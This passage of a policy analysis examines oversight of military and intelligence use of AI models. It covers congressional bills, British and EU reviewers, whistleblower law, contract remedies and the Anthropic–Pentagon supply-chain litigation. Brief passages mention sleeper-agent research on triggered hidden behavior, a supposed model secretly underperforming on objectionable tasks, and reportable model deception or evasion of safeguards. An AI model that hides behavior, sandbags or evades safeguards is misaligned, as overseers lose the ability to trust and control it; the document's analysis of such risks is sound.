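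Individual members of Congress have much less power than committees, since a subpoena normally needs the support of the chair or a majority. Six Democratic senators wrote to AI companies on March 25, 2026, and asked for replies by April 3. Their questions included whether any contract restricted the company from telling Congress about unlawful or unethical use, and how a company's cleared engineers could alert executives who had no clearance (Senator Warner's office, 2026). Both questions matter, because an engineer who sees misuse on a classified network can't simply describe it to the company's chief executive. No company's answers appear to be public.

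In a July 6 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Warren (2026), a member of the Senate Armed Services Committee, requested the full terms of the Pentagon's May agreements with eight companies, including changes either side had proposed during the talks. She also asked whether the department used AI to analyze purchased data about Americans. According to the letter, the department had given no details of the contracts in response to earlier requests from Congress. Two months later, a news outlet's lawsuit had made public parts of the OpenAI contract, whose terms Warren had been unable to get by asking.

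The annual defense bill is Congress's strongest tool because it must pass. Congress has already used it to control which models the Pentagon may use. The fiscal 2026 act bars the department from using or buying AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Controlling how the department uses an approved American model is harder, and two 2026 bills take quite different approaches.

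The June bill, *S. 4656* (Gillibrand, 2026), would require an undersecretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs to approve "high-consequence" AI in writing before the Pentagon puts it to operational use. The covered systems include those for targeting support, cyber operations and nuclear command, according to a summary from Senator Gillibrand's office. The Pentagon would have to notify the defense committees 15 days before deployment or, in certain circumstances, within 48 hours after it, Defense One (2026) reported. It would also have to identify the human responsible for each decision. Any authorization would expire after three years unless the secretary renewed it and certified compliance, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk, which listed no cosponsors for the bill. Gillibrand intended to offer parts of the bill as an amendment to the defense bill, Responsible Statecraft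 reported.

The October bill, which Gillibrand introduced with the Republican Jim Banks, regulates the companies. It is called the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, and Vincent describes its main duties:

| Duty on the company | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Report a national security incident, such as theft of a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model) | 72 hours after discovery |
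| Report a material vulnerability or worrying behavior by the model | Seven days after discovering that the issue is material |
| Certify that what it has told the Pentagon is still accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |

Companies above the bill's $100 million threshold would also have to disclose who has access to their models' weights and training, how they protect both, and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without instructions.

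As Vincent describes it, the bill doesn't cover the Pentagon's own use of the models. If an analyst asks a model to profile protesters and it complies, neither deadline starts, because nobody has stolen anything and the model has behaved as its user wanted. The reports would also go to the Pentagon, whose own conduct would be in question.

The seven-day rule could still help if a model started gathering more information about Americans than an analyst had asked for, because a company that discovered this might have to report it as worrying behavior. The June bill, which has similar deadlines, counts deception, evasion of safeguards and "unauthorized autonomous action" among the things to report (Senator Gillibrand's office (2026)). But Anthropic couldn't see how its model behaved on classified networks, so it couldn't have discovered such behavior there. The June bill would also require the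 defense secretary to tell the Armed Services Committees about an incident within seven days, which would at least inform people outside the department.

The bill's narrow scope probably helps its chances. Republicans who would never support limits on military operations may support rules aimed at Chinese spies. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes Banks presenting the reporting rules in the defense bill as a way to counter Chinese spying. The corresponding House proposal is weaker. Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed voluntary security guidance for contractors and a report to Congress by July 2028.

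Congress could achieve more by ordering an audit, as it did for the FBI's Section 702 searches. For frontier models, it could require the Pentagon's inspector general to compare a sample of prompts each year with the limits in the contracts. The details could stay secret if the inspector general published how many prompts the office had read and how many had broken a limit.

### Britain's commissioners and MI5

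Some countries have inspectors who routinely visit intelligence agencies and have some power over what the agencies do next. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge whose inspectors regularly examine the records of MI5, the domestic security service, and other agencies. The agencies must give the inspectors the information and access they need. The commissioner or one of a group of other judges must also approve most surveillance warrants after a minister signs them.

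MI5 kept intercepted messages and other surveillance data on computer systems that did not properly control who could copy the data or when it was deleted. Some staff had known of serious problems for years, but MI5 did not fully inform the commissioner, Adrian Fulford, until February 2019. Inspectors examined the systems within weeks. In April, Fulford concluded that MI5 had been handling the data unlawfully and compared it to a failing school in "special measures". Since MI5 needed the judges' approval for new warrants, Fulford could make approval depend on MI5 fixing the systems.

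The public learned of the problem from a lawsuit by the campaign group Liberty. Liberty and Privacy International then took the matter to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special court that hears complaints about surveillance and can see secret evidence. In January 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5 had unlawfully held data from late 2014 until April 2019. It also found that the Home Office had approved warrants from December 2016 without properly questioning signs of a problem. The tribunal could have cancelled the warrants and ordered MI5 to destroy the data, but it did neither because doing so might have harmed national security.

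Regular inspections therefore did not find the problem for more than four years. Inspectors sample records and talk to staff, so they can miss a faulty system for a long time if the agency doesn't mention it. They also can't assume that an agency will be candid. In July 2025 the High Court found that MI5 had given false evidence to three courts in a separate case about an informant. The British arrangement worked much better once MI5 had admitted the problem, because the commissioner already had inspectors with clearances and controlled a decision that MI5 needed. An American inspector general also has inspectors with clearances but doesn't control a decision that the agency needs.

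The equivalent for AI would be an approval that expires. A reviewer could refuse to renew an agency's permission to run a model over bulk data about the country's own citizens until the agency had fixed its logs.

### The deletion order to Europol

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which enforces privacy law at European Union institutions, had the power that American inspectors lack. Europol, the EU's police agency, collects and analyzes files from national police forces. The law allowed it to process data only on certain kinds of people, such as suspects, their contacts, victims and witnesses. But police were sending it enormous data sets, including the contents of seized phones and servers, and Europol often couldn't tell who was in them.

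The supervisor opened an inquiry in April 2019 and formally reprimanded Europol in September 2020. Europol made some changes but set no firm deadline for sorting the data. In January 2022 the supervisor ordered Europol to decide whose data it could lawfully keep within six months of receiving a data set, and to delete the rest. Europol had a year to do this for the data it already held, which The Guardian put at about four petabytes, or four million gigabytes.

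Europol and several governments objected that complex investigations take longer than six months. The objection is reasonable, since a seized server can matter to a trial years later. In June 2022, before the year was up, a new EU law gave Europol up to 18 months to sort new data, or three years in some cases, and let it keep using many of the old data sets. The supervisor challenged the provisions on old data, arguing that they retroactively legalized what it had found unlawful. In 2023 the EU's General Court dismissed the challenge because the supervisor lacked standing, without deciding whether the provisions were valid.

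The binding order lasted about six months before legislators removed much of its effect. Still, it prevented Europol from simply continuing the practice, as it might have done after a recommendation. Governments had to defend the practice openly and pass a law to permit it, with time limits that had not existed before.

### Reviews in Canada and the Netherlands

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency has begun a review of how the country's security agencies use and govern AI, but it does not appear to have published any findings yet. It can follow information from one agency to another, which American inspectors general find difficult because each covers their own department. It can also see nearly everything the agencies hold except cabinet secrets. Like an inspector general, however, it can only make recommendations.

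The Dutch review committee for the intelligence services has stronger powers over complaints. In 2022 it ordered the services to delete five bulk data sets after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained. Neither the Dutch committee nor Britain's commissioner appears to have published an inspection of how an intelligence agency uses a frontier model.

| Reviewer | Can it see an agency's classified logs? | Can it make the agency stop? |
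|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general | Yes, unless the defense secretary blocks the inquiry | No |
| GAO | Often, but it can't sue for foreign intelligence records | No |
| US privacy board | Yes, on counterterrorism, if it has a quorum | No |
| Congressional committee | If it can enforce a subpoena or the agency cooperates | Only by changing the law or the budget |
| Britain's commissioner | Yes | Partly, since judges can refuse new warrants |
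| Britain's tribunal | Yes, once someone brings a case | Yes |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | Yes, at EU agencies such as Europol | Yes |
| Canada's review agency | Yes | No |

### Whistleblowers and public records suits

A tip from inside an agency or company is often the quickest way for these reviewers to learn where to look. An intelligence employee or contractor can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. This procedure protects secrets, but it lets the agency's head see the complaint before Congress does. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, had not reached Congress about eight months after an employee filed it. Gabbard's office called the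 complaint baseless. Congressional leaders saw a version of it within days of the article.

Federal law bars defense contractors, including AI companies, from punishing employees who report a violation of law related to a contract, gross mismanagement of the contract or an abuse of authority. Employees can report to an inspector general, GAO or a member of Congress, among others. Reporting a breach of a limit that is stricter than the law may not be protected unless the breach amounts to such mismanagement or abuse. This federal law excludes contractor employees' disclosures about intelligence agencies. A separate statute covers those, but it leaves enforcement to the president instead of the courts.

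A few contract terms could fill some of this gap. The contract could state that any suspected breach of a use limit may be reported to the inspector general, and name someone at the company with a security clearance whom engineers may speak to first. It could also state that nothing in it restricts the company from informing the intelligence or armed services committees, which would answer the six senators' question about such restrictions.

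People outside the government can request records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if an agency refuses. These requests and lawsuits have produced the most detailed public evidence about the Pentagon's AI contracts, but they reveal much more about contracts than about how agencies use the models. An agency can withhold properly classified records, and judges usually defer to its view of what disclosure would endanger. It can also withhold a company's confidential business information. The act covers only existing records, so a requester can't make an agency create a log, explain an entry or let someone inspect a system.

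A requester can still ask for oversight records, which are less sensitive than the prompts. These include the number of audits an agency has done, its training figures, the blank form for reporting misuse and the titles of inspector general reports. If the Pentagon replied that it had no record of any audit of GenAI.mil, that would be an important finding and would reveal nothing about an operation.

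## What happens when a limit is broken or disputed

Suppose a whistleblower shows that a military analyst used an AI model to profile protesters, which the contract prohibited. The company, the agency and the protesters can all respond, but contract law, secrecy and the rules on who may sue weaken most of their options.

### What the company can do

The company can object, suspend the service, terminate the contract or sue. OpenAI has said it could terminate its Pentagon contract over a violation. Businesses can normally terminate contracts with each other over a violation, but a government supplier's right to do so is often more limited.

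Under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978, a supplier that accuses an agency of breach must first submit a written claim to the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the agency. If the officer rejects the claim, the supplier has 90 days to appeal to a special board or 12 months to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Standard clauses usually require the supplier to keep working in the meantime. GSA's terms for commercial software have long applied this rule to suspected breaches by the government, so a company that switched off an agency's access could itself be in breach.

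OpenAI may have more freedom because its 2025 award was a prototype agreement. Such agreements mostly fall outside the procurement rules, so the two sides could have agreed on a real right to suspend or terminate. OpenAI has not published the clause.

Even with a strong termination clause, a company can't act on a breach it doesn't know about. Anthropic couldn't see the prompts sent to Claude Gov, and Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit only after a newspaper investigation. If an agency uses a model to profile people and the company learns of it a year later, the company can stop future use, but the agency still has the profiles. If the model runs on the agency's own network, termination ends the agency's right to use its copy but doesn't remove it.

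Terminating the contract is too severe a response to most breaches. A company is unlikely to take a model away from a whole department, and lose the revenue to a competitor, because one analyst broke a limit. The department knows this, so the threat of termination deters little. A contract could provide for smaller penalties, such as suspending the analyst's account, auditing the logs of the analyst's office or withdrawing the model from that office.

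If an agency breaks a limit, the company would not achieve much by suing for damages. The Court of Federal Claims can award money but generally can't order an agency to stop using a product in a particular way, and other federal courts rarely enforce federal contracts by injunction. The company may not have lost any money, because the agency paid for the prompts that broke the limit as it did for the rest.

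*Bitmanagement Software v. United States* shows how small an award can be. The US Navy bought a German company's 3D software through a reseller and copied it onto more than 400,000 computers. The company had agreed to wide installation on condition that the Navy use a tracking program to limit how many people ran the software at once. The Navy didn't use the program properly. In 2021 an appeals court found the government liable for copyright infringement, but the final award was $154,400, or about 36 cents a copy.

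Subcontractors generally can't bring contract claims against the government. If a developer's model reaches an agency through a platform partner, the partner would have to bring the claim for the developer and risk annoying the agency, its customer.

### Contract disputes over secret work

Secrecy can prevent a court from deciding a contract case. In 1991 the Pentagon cancelled the A-12, a stealth aircraft for the Navy, and blamed the contractors, McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics. They replied that the government had withheld what it knew about stealth technology. Judges couldn't examine that defense without exposing military secrets. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that in such a case neither side gets relief and the court leaves the parties where they were. The two sides settled in 2014.

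If a dispute ended with each side keeping what it already had, an agency that had misused a model would benefit. It would keep the answers it wanted, and the company would keep its fee. A contract can reduce this risk by sending disputes to an arbitrator with a security clearance, who can see the logs.

### What the agency can do

An agency can retrain, suspend or dismiss the analyst. But a contract binds the agency, not its individual employees, so the analyst has broken a workplace rule only if the agency turned the contract's limits into instructions. Agencies can also be lenient, as the FBI was when it found negligence in only six of more than 800 matters. Discipline is very unlikely if a commander wanted the profiles.

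The agency has much stronger remedies against its supplier. It can terminate most contracts "for convenience", whenever this suits the government, and pay for the work done but not the profit the supplier expected. If the supplier has failed to perform, the agency can terminate "for default" and may charge the supplier the extra cost of a replacement. It can also debar a supplier, excluding it from federal contracts, usually for up to three years. Debarment requires notice and a chance to respond.

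The Pentagon used none of these ordinary powers as its main weapon against Anthropic.

### From the deadline to the designations

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth backed the February 27, 2026 deadline by threatening a supply chain risk designation and the use of the Defense Production Act. That Korean War law lets the president make companies accept defense orders and fill them ahead of others.

The Defense Production Act might not have forced Anthropic to comply. The act's regulations let a company reject an order from a buyer who won't meet the company's regularly established terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. It is also unclear whether a law about which orders a company fills first can make it supply a version of its product that it doesn't offer. The Pentagon never invoked the act, so no court has ruled on either question.

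On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would bar a cloud provider with military contracts from hosting Claude for anyone.

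GSA and the government's personnel office complied the same day by cutting off Claude, according to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed within a week.

Anthropic received the Pentagon's formal notices on March 4. They relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which dates from a 2010 defense bill, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

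Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. According to Lawfare, a company excluded under the 2018 act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The older statute doesn't provide for such a petition, so Anthropic challenged the two social media orders and its designation under that statute in a California district court.

On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the orders and the § 3252 designation, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

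### The two rulings

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
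| What the agency can protect | National security systems | Most information technology |
| Decision | The designation was unlawful | The exclusion was lawful |
| Vote | One judge | 2–1 |

Lin decided that Anthropic didn't fit the older definition because the statute addresses secret sabotage and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Lin wrote that a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary just because it asks probing questions or "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

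The Pentagon had also skipped steps. The law requires the secretary to decide that milder measures wouldn't work and to explain this to Congress, but the record contained only stock phrases. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary. Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the assessment instead, and it is dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

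Lin also held, on broader constitutional grounds, that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly. Michael's memo said the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". But he kept negotiating, and told Anthropic a day after the designation that a deal was very close. Because the government was still willing to sign a contract in private, Lin concluded that it wanted to punish the public criticism. At the hearing, a government lawyer wouldn't say whether the First Amendment forbids ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

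Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply before the government acted. Anthropic could easily have corrected the claim that it was able to switch off Claude during an operation. The government didn't try to defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity and conceded that no statute authorized it. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

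Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the newer statute in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. According to Bot Mutiny, they held that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk the law covers. They considered it the secretary's job to balance the dangers of a new technology.

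The wording of § 4713 makes a supplier's motive much less important. It applies to "any person", so the Pentagon didn't have to show that Anthropic was an enemy. A company can also have honorable reasons for manipulating how its product works. If Claude secretly held back on a task because Anthropic objected to it, the military would have the same problem as if a spy had tampered with the model.

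This is a broad reading of a law about sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges used a dictionary to define key terms, while Congress's own explanation of the law described different threats. In addition, the word "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and courts often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the words before it. Read that way, "manipulate" does not seem to cover an open refusal to sell on certain terms.

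The judges also rejected the free speech claim. In their view, Anthropic was excluded because it refused to accept contract terms, not because of what it said, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). This conflicts with Lin's finding much more directly than the statutory rulings do, because both courts examined the same week of events.

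Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Clearinghouse's summary says the dissent argued that Anthropic fell within the act's definition of a supply chain risk. That would be a reason to uphold the exclusion, so the summary is probably missing a "not".

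### Where the cases stand

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not ruled on the request by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases give the prediction some support, but the court rehears very few of its decisions.

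After the Pentagon reaffirmed the exclusion on June 3, Anthropic challenged that decision too, in a second petition that is part of the same case. It did so to avoid losing on the ground that it had challenged only the first decision (Foretek 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The September ruling rejected both petitions.

No appeal of Lin's August ruling appears to be public. The government did appeal the temporary order of March 26, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, paused that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Ninth Circuit doesn't have to follow the D.C. Circuit, so the constitutional disagreement could eventually reach the Supreme Court.

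For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems under § 4713, but Lin's ruling rejects the other designation, the ban on contractors' private dealings, and most agencies' orders to drop Claude. Civilian agencies can buy from Anthropic, and GSA expanded its agreement with the company in October.

### The government's case

The Pentagon doesn't need to prove that Anthropic planned sabotage. Both statutes concern risk, and acting only after a failure in combat would be too late. Judges also know far less than military officials about the harm such a failure would cause.

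This argument has a technical basis, since nobody can work out everything a model will do by reading its file of numbers. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said at the hearing. The Pentagon tests each version of Claude before using it, but testing can miss behavior that appears only in rare conditions. Anthropic's researchers demonstrated this in 2024, when they trained models to act normally until a trigger appeared and found that standard safety training didn't remove the hidden behavior.

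The Pentagon also had a reason to worry about Anthropic in particular. The company openly trains its values into its models, and it told the court that giving up its limits on Claude would erode its founding purpose. A future model might decline a lawful task, or do it badly, without anyone at Anthropic intending harm. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created by a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

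Declining to buy Claude would not have removed it from military use either, because contractors build it into products they sell to the military. Lin thought the ordinary debarment rules could deal with subcontractors, but those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, a category that may include much of what Anthropic sells.

A supplier's loyalty matters most when the military can't do without that supplier. Threatening to treat Anthropic as essential under the Defense Production Act and then as a danger is therefore less contradictory than Lin thought.

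The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black box model. If the danger is hidden behavior, every supplier poses it, including those that accept "any lawful use" and train their models just as privately. Openly demanding a contract term is also poor evidence that a company plans to tamper with its model, because a company willing to do that would have little reason to argue about the contract. The government's case strongly supports testing models carefully and having several suppliers, but it gives weaker support for excluding one supplier and trusting the rest.

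### What a supplier can still enforce

Neither ruling gives a company the right to sell to the government on its own terms. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Even if Anthropic had won both cases, the Pentagon could have replaced Claude with a model whose maker accepted every lawful use. NSPM-11, the June memorandum, now directs agencies to end contracts with companies that insist on limits.

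The rulings affect how much a company stands to lose, beyond the contract itself, by insisting on a limit. Anthropic estimated that the February and March measures together would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue. Its Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. If "multiple billions" means at least two, the threatened loss was at least ten times the agreement's maximum value. A company facing a loss that large would usually give in, whatever it thought of its chances in court.

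Lin's ruling removes most of that threat by protecting the company's other customers, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling restores part of it. Lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The Justice Department had told Lin that the § 3252 designation left contractors free to use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and even to write software for a national security system under a general license (Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*). But those assurances concerned the designation that Lin set aside. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September decision leaves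 contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

Publicity was one of the few ways Anthropic could apply pressure, and using it has become riskier. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that companies may be more careful about making disputes with the Pentagon public. That would be bad for oversight, because the public learned about the disputed limits largely from Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon.

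Enforcing a limit after signing may be riskier for a company than demanding one beforehand. The statutory definition covers manipulating a product to "deny" or "disrupt" its use. If OpenAI found that the Pentagon was profiling protesters and suspended the service, a government lawyer could say that the suspension denied or disrupted the product's use. OpenAI could answer that exercising a contractual right is not manipulation, but no court has decided this, and the exclusion could take effect before the case ended.

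A supplier can reduce the risk of being accused of sabotage when it enforces a limit by writing the procedure into the contract. For example, the Pentagon might have ten days to answer a suspected breach before a reviewer with a security clearance checks the logs, and any suspension would apply only to the office responsible. The Pentagon would find it harder to call this sabotage because it had agreed to each step.

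Suppliers would also have more power if several of them wanted the same prohibition, since the Pentagon could not simply switch to another supplier. They would have to decide on it separately, because competitors who agree to refuse a customer together can violate antitrust law. But the Pentagon already has suppliers that have accepted its terms.

### Remedies for the person who was profiled

The protesters can't sue over the contract, because courts rarely let members of the public enforce a federal agreement they didn't sign. They would need to show that the agency broke a law and that they have standing, which means a real injury that the agency caused and a court can remedy. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Section 702 surveillance, 5–4, because the lawyers and journalists who sued couldn't show that the government would intercept their messages. A protester whose profile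 is stored on a classified network would have the same difficulty.

Even a person who discovers that an agency misused their records may recover no damages. Stanmore Cooper, a pilot, hid his HIV status from aviation regulators, who learned of it when the Social Security Administration shared his records. Cooper sued under the Privacy Act for emotional distress. The Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that the act's "actual damages" cover only financial loss. Most people whom an agency unlawfully profiles with a model will feel distressed or frightened, but few will be able to prove a financial loss.

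Congress could choose remedies that rely less on either the supplier or proof of financial loss. Existing law has examples of each.

| Remedy | Who starts it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | Federal prosecutors | They work for the same executive branch as the agency |
| Fixed damages | The person harmed | That person has to find out |
| Exclusion of evidence | A defendant | It matters only if a case reaches court |
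| Funding condition | Congress | It usually lasts a year |

Prosecutors seldom seek criminal penalties against officials who followed legal advice. Nobody went to prison for running the warrantless surveillance program that began after the September 11 attacks. Criminal penalties are more useful against an employee who uses agency systems to look up a former partner than against a program that agency leaders approved.

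Fixed damages avoid the problem in Cooper. The tax code lets people claim $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure of their tax information, even if they can't prove a larger loss. If all 47,289 records that the IRS sent to ICE were unlawful disclosures, the bill could reach about $47 million. The government isn't liable if it misread the disclosure rules in good faith, and plaintiffs still need standing. But a similar rule for AI profiles would give an agency a financial reason to keep its analysts within the limits.

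Excluding evidence works well when the police want a conviction, because an unlawful search can lose them the case, but intelligence officers often have no trial in mind. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that the rule generally doesn't apply to deportation hearings, so it would rarely restrain ICE. Courts also don't usually exclude evidence just because an agency broke its own policy. In a 1979 case, tax agents recorded a suspect without the approval their rules required, and the Court let prosecutors use the recordings. Congress would therefore have to require exclusion by statute, as it did for unlawful wiretaps of phone calls, and make prosecutors tell defendants when a model helped identify them.

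Funding conditions can stop a use before anyone is harmed. An official who spends money that Congress has withheld violates the Antideficiency Act, and the agency must report the violation to the president and Congress. A condition can sometimes help individuals too. Since 2014, Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that defendants who had fully complied with those laws could ask a judge to stop their prosecutions.

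A ban on funding AI surveillance of protesters could work in the same way for anyone the government charged with a crime. For everyone else, enforcement would depend on an auditor tracing the spending, which is difficult when an analyst uses a model the agency has already paid for. Congress could require the agency to certify each year, based on its logs, that no one had used the model for the forbidden purpose. Congress could also withhold part of the next year's money until an inspector general had checked the certification.
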